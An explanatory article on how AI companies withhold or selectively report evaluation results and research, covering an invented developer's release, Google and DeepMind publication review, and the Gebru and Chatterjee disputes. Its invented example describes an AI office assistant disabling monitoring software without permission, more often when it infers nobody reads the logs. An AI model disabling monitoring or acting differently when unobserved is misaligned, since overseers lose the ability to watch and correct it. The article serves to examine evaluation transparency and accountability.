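# Whistleblowing in AI labs about withheld evaluation results and research

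## What counts as a suppressed result, and who is a whistleblower?

A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. At companies that build AI models, some disclosures concern test results, research papers or incident records that insiders believe the company held back, softened or reported selectively. Developers of the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run evaluations, which test what a new model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. They then publish some of the results alongside the model in a document called a system card, or a model card at some companies.

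The company that sells a model also runs most of the tests on it and chooses which results to publish. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have an incentive to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively. Before 2020, outsiders could obtain the code, models and methods behind most leading AI systems, but *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a later shift to limited and selective transparency. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that most of what the public knows about developers' practices comes from the developers themselves, who disclose it by choice, by custom or under a legal duty. They treat disclosure by employees as the exception.

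### From test run to publication

The following example is invented. Norvane, a developer, is about to release a model that works as an office assistant. Ines, a safety researcher there, wants to know whether the model will switch off monitoring software that slows it down. She writes 200 tasks in which such software gets in the way and counts how often the model disables it without permission. Her plan is to test an early version of the model and the final one, and a rate above 10% should delay the release.

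If Norvane had preregistered the plan by putting a dated copy on public record before the first run, readers could compare it with the published results. But preregistration is "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, according to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions change measured safety.

The early version disables the monitor in 36 of 200 tasks, or 18%. A colleague repeats the test with an added instruction to leave monitoring alone, and the count falls to 8, or 4%. Both figures are correct, but a reader needs to know the test conditions for each. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state the exact model version, whether it matched the one released, which safeguards were active, how the testers prompted the model and how many runs produced the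 score. They expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative scores in most cases, since one dangerous answer can matter more than a harmless average.

Repeating an evaluation and publishing only the best run can by itself improve the reported figure. Suppose a model's true rate is 10% on a measure where lower is better, and each run uses 200 freshly drawn tasks. The measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. Someone who makes five runs and publishes the lowest rate will, on average, report about 7.5% without falsifying any numbers. For this reason, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) advises reviewers to ask how many configurations the researchers tested and whether they added their robustness checks only afterwards.

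When scoring, Ines also has to decide whether a model breaks the rule if it asks for permission and then goes ahead without waiting for the answer. If she counts those cases as passes, her 36 failures drop to 22, a failure rate of 11%. *Safety Under Scaffolding* showed experimentally that the scoring method could create an apparent safety finding or reverse it.

Then Norvane brings the launch forward, and Ines has to stop testing the final version after 50 tasks, with 7 failures. The observed failure rate is 14%, but with so few tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7% to 26%, so nobody at Norvane knows whether the released model's true rate is above or below the 10% line.

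Ines puts all of this into an internal report, which her manager condenses to one page for the executives who decide on the release. That page says the model "rarely" disables monitoring "under standard instructions". It leaves out the unfinished test and Ines's objection to the word "rarely". McCaslin and colleagues want the public document to include both kinds of information: how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment, and any notable disagreement about what they meant. Norvane's executives approve the release, and the person writing the system card works from the same page and publishes the 4% figure.

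Ines also drafts a paper about the 18% figure. It goes to publication review, the company's internal approval process for papers, posts and reports by its staff. The reviewers hold it for seven months and cut the exact prompts that set off the behaviour. They reject a second draft, in which she reports that the model disables the monitor more often when the task text suggests that nobody reads the logs.

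### Five kinds of missing result

Norvane's release contains five different gaps, which public argument easily runs together.

| What happened to the result | At Norvane (invented) | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Never produced, because the test ended early | The final version went through 50 of 200 tasks | Nothing |
| Produced and withheld | Reviewers refused the draft about unread logs | Nothing |
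| Published selectively | The system card has the 4% and omits the 18% | A favourable figure |
| Published late | The paper with the 18% appeared seven months after review began | The unfavourable figure, after customers have adopted the model |
| Withheld for a defensible reason | Reviewers cut the prompts that trigger the behaviour | A gap, perhaps with a note |

An unfinished test and a withheld result look the same from outside, but they support different accusations. Norvane never properly measured the final version's failure rate, so nobody there hid it. The complaint is about diligence, and the evidence would be the test plan, the launch calendar and a log that ends at task 50. Haste is a common explanation. McCaslin and colleagues describe testers working under intense time pressure on aggressive commercial schedules, which raises the risk of error even when nobody wants to conceal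 anything. The evidence for a withheld result is the result itself, in a file, a draft or a message.

Selective reporting means publishing favourable results while leaving out unfavourable ones, or choosing the conditions that make a result look better. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive outcome. Some runs can reasonably go unreported, because testers make pilot runs and discover broken set-ups, and a system card that listed them all would be unreadable. The useful test is whether the team set its rule for choosing which runs to report before it saw the results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) includes several items on selective reporting in a long checklist for evaluation reports. Under the checklist, a report should disclose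 whether the developer tested earlier versions and left them out, who received the results and when, and how the developer guards against evaluations going unreported, known as "file-drawer" risks.

Delaying a result matters because people act without it in the meantime. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a deadline for some results. According to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results before or when it deploys a new model. The law defines catastrophic risk as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a finding about office monitoring software would probably fall outside it. If a company uses a model only in-house, it sends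 summaries of its risk assessments to a state office instead, and the state's public-records law does not cover them. A developer can therefore keep a good deal from the public without breaking this law.

From here on, "suppression" means a decision to keep a finding from its intended readers because it is unwelcome. Because this definition depends on motive, a case in any row of the table could be suppression. Even the unfinished test would qualify if an executive had stopped it because the early figures looked bad.

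### Defensible reasons, and how to test them

Most critics would accept, in principle, four main reasons that companies give for withholding results or research. Publication might give attackers a method, expose users' data, or reveal trade secrets. The work might also be poor, for example because the grader was faulty or the test questions were in the model's training data.

Bommasani and colleagues accept the first three as real interests but think they justify withholding less than companies might claim. A developer can usually publish the general nature of a risk without weakening security, especially if other researchers have shown the same risk in other models. Details of a specific vulnerability should go first to those who can fix it. Most of the disclosures Bommasani and colleagues want contain no personal information; the exceptions are internal training data and detailed usage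 records. Publishing facts that competitors already know does a company little harm, and the company can give more sensitive facts to a government in confidence.

SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but not to avoid embarrassment. The developer must describe and justify any redaction, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

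An investigator trying to tell suppression from a defensible decision would first look at what the company cut. If the hazard lay in Ines's prompts, removing the prompts dealt with it, and the company would need another reason to remove the 18% as well. A company undermines its explanation if it calls a type of detail too dangerous to publish when the result is bad but publishes it when the result is good. Reviewers who object to a paper's quality are doing ordinary scientific work if they name the flaw, let the researcher fix it and hold flattering papers to the same standard. A reason that someone wrote down before the result came in is hard to dismiss as a pretext.

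McCaslin and colleagues propose a check that doesn't depend on knowing anyone's motives. The developer leaves the sensitive details out of the public report, shows them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that party's statement in the report. A company that cites a hazard but refuses to show the material to anyone has a weaker case for withholding it than one that follows this procedure.

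The most direct evidence of why a finding was withheld would be a message from a decision-maker giving the real reason, such as that it must not appear before the launch. Even that would often explain only part of the decision, because a finding can be both hazardous and unwelcome, and the people who voted to withhold it may have had different reasons.

### What outsiders cannot see

Anyone with access to a released model can test it, but outsiders cannot test the version that the company did not release, count the runs it discarded or read the draft its reviewers refused. Even published results rarely come from more than one source. Reuel and colleagues gathered about 102,000 reported results on 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard test). Where several organisations had reported on the same measure,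 their figures differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Such a difference does not prove distortion, as Ines's 18% and 4% show, but readers often lack the details to explain it, because 96.5% of the entries omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

Careful system cards also have gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined three of the most detailed system cards from spring 2025, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were weak in providing examples of test material and in describing the conditions under which testers elicited the models' abilities.

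Employees can supply some of this missing information. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law-review article on algorithms and civil rights, argues that companies know far more than the public about their proprietary systems, and that whistleblower protection is one way to narrow the gap. But an insider's testimony is generally stronger evidence that a result exists than of why it was withheld. Ines knows that the 18% exists because she measured it, and she knows that the reviewers refused her second draft. She may only be able to infer their reasons from a short email or the mood of a meeting.

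### What an insider can do

Ines might first complain internally to her manager, a compliance officer or the board. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) proposes a unit that could receive such complaints, advise the employee and take the case to the board without going through management. She might also report to a regulator or another public authority, leak documents to a journalist, or resign and explain publicly why. Norvane might also assign her to work with a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests its models or reviews its safety claims.

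Only some of these acts are whistleblowing. An internal complaint counts if it concerns wrongdoing or danger and reaches someone with the power to respond. A resignation letter counts only if it discloses a hidden fact, and many people leave over strategy or values without disclosing one. Leaking next year's product plans does not count, and neither does authorised contact with an evaluator, which is part of the job.

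Bommasani and colleagues explain that legal protection from retaliation tends to depend on what is disclosed and through which channel, and that many existing statutes cover only violations of law. An employee who sends a memo to a regulator can therefore be in a different legal position than if she had sent it to a newspaper, and one who reports that a company broke its own safety policy may be reporting nothing illegal. SB 53 narrows that second gap in one area, since large developers must now comply with the catastrophic-risk frameworks they publish and may not make materially false or misleading statements about that compliance.

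An internal complaint adds credibility because it creates a dated record from before any public quarrel and shows that the company knew. A leaked document can be checked against other documents, whereas readers of an anonymous account without one have to trust both the source and the journalist. A named resignation gains credibility because the person gave up a job. People who leave are sometimes angry, but their claims can still be true. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, and judged that at least 87% acted partly from moral motives and at least a third partly from a grudge.

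One person often reports through several channels in turn. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the first reports stayed inside the organisation, while at least 83% of the last ones went outside it. Beri and Baker drew their cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so the sample leaves out people who complained internally and then stopped, either because they got a satisfactory answer or because they gave up. It probably also understates how often whistleblowers seek anonymity, as only four of the 30 did.

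Authorised contact with an evaluator carries the least risk for the employee, but its value depends on terms the company sets. Bommasani and colleagues want readers to know how long an evaluator had access, whether the developer paid for the work and what the evaluator may disclose. Ines can answer the evaluator's questions about the tests Norvane has put on the agenda. If she also mentions the refused draft, she goes beyond her assignment and makes a disclosure of her own.

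## How do AI labs decide what their researchers may publish?

Norvane's reviewers held Ines's paper for seven months, cut part of it and refused her second draft. Real companies have similar powers over their researchers' work. Journalists have relied on internal webpages, emails and interviews with staff to learn how Google has used these powers, first in its own research division and later at DeepMind, the London AI lab it bought in 2014.

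### The reviewers and their powers

In December 2020 Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, explained part of the procedure in an email to staff. Researchers had to submit a paper two weeks before the outside deadline, Columbia Journalism Review reported, and an internal team then read it and could refuse permission to publish. Dean wrote that one paper "didn't meet our bar for publication", partly because it "ignored too much relevant research". *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (Dave and Dastin, Reuters, 2020) reported that reviewers also looked for slips such as disclosing trade secrets.

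Companies and scientific journals both review papers for quality, but a scientist rejected by one journal can submit to another, while a company's refusal applies everywhere for as long as the author works there. The people who make that decision also work for the company whose product she may be criticising.

An author who disagrees with requested changes can argue against them. One Google employee described a "long-haul" review in which researchers exchanged more than 100 emails with the reviewers who had asked for changes. Such a negotiation is a weaker safeguard than an appeal to someone who had no part in the decision.

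A company can also let a paper appear without the company's name on it. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, said the company fired her after she refused to either retract a critical paper or remove the Google authors' names from it. Google said she resigned, Bloomberg reported. DeepMind distanced itself from a paper after publication, according to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*. Marcus Hutter, a senior researcher at DeepMind, had co-written the paper with Oxford researchers, and it claimed that AI could one day wipe out humanity. Hutter also held an honorary university post in Australia, and a second affiliation of that kind makes it easier for a company to treat a paper as somebody else's.

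### Google's "sensitive topics" review

In 2020 Google added a review for research on subjects it considered sensitive. Three employees told Dave and Dastin that the policy began in June, and eight current and former employees said it was in addition to the standard check. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing a subject on its list of sensitive topics, so the review could begin before a paper was written.

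Google required an extra round of review for research on dozens of subjects. These included face analysis and sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation, as well as China, Israel, the oil industry, COVID-19, insurance, religion and systems that recommend content. Studies of bias in Google's own services also needed the extra review.

Google told staff on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Reviewers who stop studies on reputational grounds can usefully block careless work, such as a study that sorts people by race, but they can also suppress an accurate study of bias in a Google product, because either could embarrass the company.

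Dave and Dastin found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

| Subject of the paper | Before review | After review | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | Warned of "disinformation" and "political polarization"; mentioned YouTube | Said such systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content"; named no Google products | A draft that Reuters saw, and correspondence that someone read out to its reporters |
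| AI for understanding a foreign language | Referred to mistakes by Google Translate | Said the authors used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, that they fixed inaccurate translations | One unnamed source and the published text |
| Personal and copyrighted text that a language model can reveal from its training data | Said such leaks could infringe copyright or break European privacy law | Left out the legal risks | One unnamed source, and later an email by a co-author |

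Shortly before the paper on recommendations was published in the summer of 2020, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and added, "This doesn't mean we should hide from the real challenges". A list of harms in the draft became a list of benefits in the published version, which makes it difficult to read the message as merely advice on style. The published paper also did not credit the Google researchers, and Dave and Dastin could not establish why.

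On 8 February 2021, Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of the paper on training data, emailed hundreds of colleagues about edits he said company lawyers had required. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Change Review Process Of Scientist Work*, which relays Reuters' account of the email, the lawyers had him change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". They also required the authors to delete references to Google technology and the finding that the AI leaked copyrighted content. Carlini called the edits "deeply insidious".

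Lawyers had an understandable reason for some of this. If a Google scientist writes in a Google paper that a practice may break European law, an opponent can quote the sentence in court, and the scientist is probably not an expert on that law. That reason applies to the legal conclusions, but it hardly explains why a scientist may not call a result a concern. It also doesn't justify removing the observation itself, which the researchers were qualified to make.

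Google declined to comment on the Reuters investigation. In a public note that month about Gebru's departure, Dean said the company had "a strong track record of publishing work that challenges the status quo", according to Axios' *Tech research becomes hazardous ground* (2020). He also said its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI development in the previous year. Four staff researchers, including Margaret Mitchell, who led the ethics team with Gebru, told Dave and Dastin that Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of possible harms. Both accounts can be true, since a company can publish 200 papers on responsible AI and still soften the passages about its own products.

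Google promised changes on 19 February 2021, when it closed an internal inquiry into Gebru's departure. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reports that the changes included a more streamlined process for publishing research. In a memo seen by Bloomberg, Dean conceded that the existing process had too many intersecting parts and that staff could not always tell what counted as sensitive. He promised a single process from start to finish, with guidance on "who is accountable at each step".

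Reuters also heard a recording of a staff meeting held the same day. Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, said teams were already trying out a questionnaire to assess a project's risks and help its authors through review. She expected to introduce it by the end of June and said most papers would need no extra vetting. Dean told staff that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing" and that he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules.

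These promises dealt with confusion and delay, but the researchers had mainly complained about Google's reasons for changing their papers. Bloomberg pointed out that Dean did not say whether the ethics team could critically examine technology in Google's commercial products. A reviewer could still ask for a positive tone while following a clear, fast procedure with a named person accountable for each step.

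### Tighter rules at Google DeepMind

Google merged its Brain research group, where Carlini worked, into DeepMind in 2023. In 2025 he left for Anthropic and published *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), which includes part of the explanation he had given his colleagues. He wrote that getting papers approved at DeepMind had become "considerably more difficult" since he joined, and that he had managed to publish only because he was willing to "force [his] way through, regardless of what the rules say". He blamed DeepMind's leadership and praised his day-to-day managers.

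Carlini's post appeared on 5 March 2025. On 1 April the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists had told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals to publish, and certain papers had to wait six months, according to the summary of the report in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The embargo applied to strategically sensitive work on generative AI and was meant to keep competitors from benefiting.

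The scientists said DeepMind also refused to publish some research for reasons that had little to do with protecting techniques. It held back comparisons that put Gemini, Google's main family of models, in a bad light, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. It also blocked some papers on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems because it did not want to appear "hostile". Such research included work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

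An embargo on a new training method makes commercial sense because a rival could copy the method. A comparison in which Gemini loses offers rivals little to copy and would most interest customers choosing between products, so withholding it looks much more like suppression. The refusals about OpenAI are harder to explain, because Google had a commercial interest in publicising a competitor's flaws. It may have feared that OpenAI would respond in kind. ChatGPT's users lost a warning from people well placed to give one, unless DeepMind told OpenAI privately.

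*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports DeepMind's reply that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. ITdaily adds that the company acknowledged a change of policy. The company and its critics therefore agree that the rules changed but disagree about the purpose. DeepMind does not answer the specific claims about Gemini comparisons or rivals' weaknesses in either account.

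Seven sources are reasonable support for a claim about general policy, particularly when the company concedes part of it. The claims about individual papers are harder to assess. Without a title or a draft, an outsider can't tell whether a blocked paper was sound, and a disappointed author is not the best judge of that. Carlini gave his account under his own name, but he was about to join a competitor, and he chose not to publish the details of his complaints because he saw no compelling public interest in them. He also wrote the 2021 email, so the two accounts come from one researcher's long disagreement with Google and cannot count as independent evidence.

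DeepMind has published some alarming conclusions. In the same week as the Financial Times report, it released a 145-page safety paper warning that human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and might "permanently destroy humanity" (Nolan, 2025). Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief AI readiness officer, had signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war, according to Fortune (2026). But a lab can freely publish general warnings about future AI and still restrict findings that would tell customers its own product, such as Gemini, does worse than a competing model.

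### The case for strict review

Google has good reason to worry about competitors. Its researchers developed the transformer, the design on which most current language models rest, and published it. OpenAI built its GPT models on that design while Google was slow to profit from it. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* cites a DeepMind researcher who told the Financial Times they could not imagine the lab releasing the transformer paper today. Shareholders might ask why a company should fund such work and immediately give it to its rivals. A six-month delay is also short by the standards of academic publishing.

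When a lab withholds research, everyone who would have built on it loses out. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing work as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold predicts protein structures, and Sherwood News reports that more than two million researchers have used its second version. Abildgaard's remark was a prediction about future projects, and she has a stake in open publication because her company develops AI for scientific research.

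Even Carlini accepts that companies need not publish their work on training the best models and designing products. But he thinks research on security and on flaws in machine learning should be open by default, because nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe and safety should not be a competitive advantage. That principle would settle many cases. A company could keep a faster training method private, for example, but would publish a paper showing that a model leaks personal data. The principle works less well when a safety paper depends on details of how the company trained the model, because the paper then describes both the flaw and a trade secret.

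Carlini believed Anthropic drew the line in the same place. Before accepting a job there, he spent more than twenty hours talking to its staff, from co-founders to junior researchers. He also admitted that he had received special treatment and did not know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. Other researchers at Anthropic could not rely on a promise made to Carlini, and a new recruit's impression is weak evidence of how reviewers behave when a result hurts the company.

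A written, public policy would be more useful to staff and outsiders. Dave and Dastin found that Google's public website promised its scientists "substantial" freedom, while the list of sensitive subjects was on internal pages. A reader of the website could not have known that a study of bias in a Google service needed extra clearance. Publishing the list would not have made the rule fairer, but readers could have considered it when they saw how much Google was publishing on a subject.

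Misuse is another reason for review. A security paper on extracting private text from a language model, for example, can help an attacker do the same. Reviewers can ask the authors to remove a working method or to wait until the developer has fixed the flaw. The reported edits to the 2020 paper on training data changed its tone, legal discussion and references to Google. None removed a working method or delayed publication for a fix, so concern about misuse does not explain them.

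Review can also catch mistakes. Dean objected that Gebru's paper dwelt on possible harms and did not discuss efforts to reduce them, a point an outside peer reviewer might also make. Mitchell objected to refusals on grounds "not in line with high-quality peer review", not to quality control, and said such refusals would amount to "a serious problem of censorship".

Early review also helps authors, because they can learn in the first week that the company will refuse a paper, before they spend what may be a year on it. But an early refusal may leave no draft or result, only a conversation about an idea.

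### Projects that researchers never start

Researchers can learn what reviewers dislike by seeing what happens to colleagues, and they have career reasons to avoid it. "If you're not allowed to publish, that's a career killer for a researcher," one of the Financial Times' sources said, according to ITdaily. If one of two good ideas would mean 100 emails with company reviewers, a researcher has a strong incentive to choose the other.

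This behaviour can make a strict system look lenient. Suppose twelve researchers at Norvane each have an idea for a study critical of the company's own model. In the first year, all twelve write papers and reviewers refuse six. In the second year, twelve researchers have similar ideas, but eight drop them because they expect trouble. The other four choose their mildest findings, and reviewers refuse one. Norvane's management could truthfully report that the refusal rate fell from 50% to 25%, even though the number of critical papers published fell from six to three.

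The evidence that this happens at real companies is mostly indirect. Google's 2020 policy made it possible, since researchers had to consult lawyers and public relations staff before they pursued a sensitive subject. The remark about the transformer paper shows that at least one DeepMind scientist had a clear idea of what the lab would no longer release. Carlini's post is also indirect evidence, because a less established colleague might not have dared to force papers through. But Carlini himself kept publishing on his subject and eventually left.

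Departures could change a lab's research even if those who stayed became no more cautious, because the people who most want to publish would leave first. ITdaily reports that some researchers left DeepMind directly because of the restrictions. According to figures Nolan published in August 2026 from Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff through public information, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about two to one. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

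That timing is weak evidence of a cause. Over the same period, Google reorganised DeepMind around Gemini, and rivals offered its staff large sums. The five current and former employees who spoke to Nolan attributed the recent departures to those offers, valuable shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, low morale, and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Zeki's figures also include engineers, many of whom may never have wanted to publish.

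A contract can restrict what researchers publish even after they leave a lab. Some DeepMind contracts in Britain barred staff from criticising Google for life, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, but a Google executive later told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave.

The evidence that Google's reviewers changed finished papers is much stronger than the evidence that researchers abandoned projects. Reuters had a draft, correspondence and the published texts, and Carlini later gave a co-author's account. For abandoned projects, there are only plausible incentives and a few researchers' remarks, with no count of the ideas that staff gave up. Google could provide a partial count if it kept a log of the projects that researchers raised with its lawyers from June 2020 onwards and then dropped.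 An outsider could compare the subjects that the same researchers chose before and after that date, though a change might also reflect new interests or the company's shift towards products.

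## What have researchers said about findings their employers held back?

In two disputes at Google, enough documents became public for outsiders to compare the rejected paper with the company's reasons for rejecting it. The first dispute began in 2020 over a critique of large language models, and the second was over a rebuttal of Google's research on chip design. In 2025 employees made similar complaints about economic research at OpenAI and child-safety research at Meta.

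### Timnit Gebru and "Stochastic Parrots"

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper that Timnit Gebru refused to retract, is about whether language models can be too big. She wrote it with four other Google researchers and an academic from the University of Washington, according to Fortune (2020). VentureBeat reported in *AI ethics pioneer's exit from Google involved research into risks and inequality* that the draft also covered who benefits from these models and who is harmed. It contained no new experiments. The authors cited earlier studies on the energy used in training and the difficulty of documenting bias in vast collections of text, according to a magazine account quoted in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*. They mentioned BERT, a Google model, more than a dozen times.

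Google was therefore rejecting an argument based on published studies. Doing so could keep the company's name off the argument, but anyone else could have used the same studies to make it.

Gebru described the refusal in an email to an internal group for women at Google Brain. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed it in full, along with an email Jeff Dean sent to staff after she left. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy teams about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. For two months, neither team sent her any objections. Then her manager's manager called a meeting with about two and a half hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by 27 November. Her own manager was allowed to read her the criticisms from a "privileged and confidential" document, but she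 could not learn who had written them. She wrote that she answered the points she could make out and then received another order to retract.

According to Dean, the authors shared the paper one day before the conference deadline instead of two weeks before, and it went to the conference before Google's reviewers had responded. He claimed that it fell below Google's bar because it ignored relevant research, and cited work showing that newer models use energy much more efficiently, as well as work on reducing bias.

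The two accounts of the timing could both be true, because Gebru could have announced the project early and still submitted the finished text late. Dean probably knew about it by the autumn. According to Language Log's extract, he praised Gebru in an annual review in October, and she told him about the paper in her reply.

Dean's criticisms do not explain why the authors had to retract. Authors can usually just add a missing citation, and Dean acknowledged in the same email that papers often need changes during review. Gebru wrote that the November deadline had nothing to do with the conference's schedule, though Google could argue that withdrawal was the only way to stop a paper already submitted to the conference. One academic outside Google who read the draft called it "middle of the road". Another, Julien Cornebise of University College London, thought it "very solid and well-researched",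 according to Bio-IT World's *Google Wades Into Controversy with Dismissal of AI Ethicist Timnit Gebru* (2020).

Gebru replied to the order with conditions for staying at Google. Dean wrote that she wanted to know everyone he and Megan Kacholia, another research executive, had consulted, and that she would otherwise leave and "work on an end date". Google treated this as a resignation. Gebru said she had never offered to resign and, according to MIT Technology Review (2020), that she had asked to negotiate a last date. Even in Dean's account, she expected to agree on a date, but Google ended her employment at once. The company also reportedly called her email to colleagues "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". An employer doesn't need to cite misconduct to accept a resignation, so that complaint fits a dismissal better. Platformer's documents don't include Gebru's list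 of conditions or the confidential review, the two records that would help most to settle the argument.

VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) reported that some computer scientists responded by refusing to review Google's AI papers for conferences. Conferences depend on unpaid reviewers, and Google contributed more papers to them than any other organisation. Google employees published an open letter asking senior managers to explain who had rejected the paper and why.

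Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead and a co-author of the paper, in February 2021. It said she had moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Press reports said she had been searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. If so, both sides may have been describing the same act. Her dismissal is weaker evidence of suppression than the order to retract the paper, because Google's stated reason was her handling of data, not a paper.

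By then a computer science conference had accepted the paper, according to Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), and it appeared in March. The published version lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Acceptance shows that independent reviewers thought the work was worth publishing, though they and a company's reviewers may judge different drafts by different standards.

Later evidence on the paper's content is mixed. Dean and other Google researchers calculated in 2021 that an estimate of training emissions repeated in the paper was 88 times too high for the Google project it described. Their calculation supports Dean's doubts about the energy figures, but it came out after the dispute, so the authors could not have cited it. Alex Hanna, a former member of Gebru's team, called the paper "pretty prescient" in Tech Brew's *How Google's 2021 AI ethics debate foreshadowed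 the future* (2023). Hanna was not a neutral source, because she then worked at the institute Gebru had founded.

### Satrajit Chatterjee and the chip-design paper

The second Google dispute was about measurements that other engineers could try to repeat. A computer chip contains millions of small components and some large ones called macros, such as blocks of memory. Engineers have to decide where each macro should go. A good layout keeps the wiring short, which generally saves power and lets signals travel faster.

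Google researchers led by Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini trained a system to place macros by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through repeated, scored attempts. They wrote in an April 2020 preprint that in under six hours it could produce layouts "superhuman or comparable" to those of human experts. Nature published a later version on 9 June 2021. Dean was an author of both versions.

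A claim like this depends on the baseline, the existing method that researchers use for comparison. A new system can beat human engineers and still be no advance if ordinary software beats them by more. Chip designers already had commercial layout tools and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and accepts harmful ones less often as it goes on. A fair test gives each method similar designs, enough computing time and a competent operator.

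Satrajit Chatterjee had a doctorate in automated chip design and managed a Google team that had to judge whether the new method was worth selling. *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (Chatterjee, 2023), the main document in his lawsuit against Google, gives his account. He swore under penalty of perjury to the facts he knew firsthand, but the complaint presents only one side's case, and his lawyers chose which emails to quote.

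In the summer of 2020 his team circulated slides that described commercial tools as competitive with Google's method and criticised the earlier comparison. In that comparison, the Google team had run the tools on default settings, without having their makers install or tune them, while adjusting its own method for each design. More than a third of the runs with a tool from Cadence, a design-software company, failed to finish. According to Chatterjee, the Google team counted these as defeats for Cadence without finding out why they had failed.

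He later told Dean that Google's method had come first on 13 of 20 designs, but that eight different variants of it had produced those wins. A side with more entries wins more often by luck. If all eight variants competed on every design against human engineers and two commercial tools, and all eleven competitors were equally good, one of the eight would come first on 14 to 15 of the 20 designs on average. Thirteen wins would then be weak evidence that the method was superior. Chatterjee does not establish that the team ran every variant on every design, so this calculation cannot show that the method was no better than its rivals.

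Meanwhile, Google was discussing a cloud-computing deal, potentially worth $120 million, with a design-software firm that the complaint calls Company S. The firm asked how its own tool had performed. In an email of 1 September 2020, Goldie proposed telling the firm that Google did not want to focus on turning the method into a product. She wrote that the firm would "naturally assume" from this that the method did not compare all that favourably. Chatterjee regards the email as proof that Goldie was deliberately withholding information to win the contract. But she also wrote that her team did not know how the method would perform on other designs, and that it was safest to make no claim either way because Google wanted to keep the firm's trust. The email is good evidence that she preferred to hint at the answer rather than state it, but it is weaker evidence that she committed fraud.

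In October 2020 Chatterjee sent Dean and the method's creators results in which simulated annealing reliably beat reinforcement learning. A memo in November led to a long argument among managers. One manager accused Chatterjee of undermining colleagues. Another, Eli Collins, saw no cheating. He thought excited researchers had perhaps hyped early results and a sceptic was "rationally worried" about overselling to a partner. The managers eventually suggested a joint study to reconcile the two teams' findings.

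Chatterjee's team finished that study around March 2021. Simulated annealing and reinforcement learning reached similar results on most designs, but annealing ran faster and did better on crowded ones. A member of Goldie and Mirhoseini's team repeated the experiments and got consistent results, which probably makes this the most reliable of the internal evidence. It supports the conclusion that reinforcement learning worked but had no clear advantage over annealing on these designs, a more modest finding than either "superhuman" performance or fraud.

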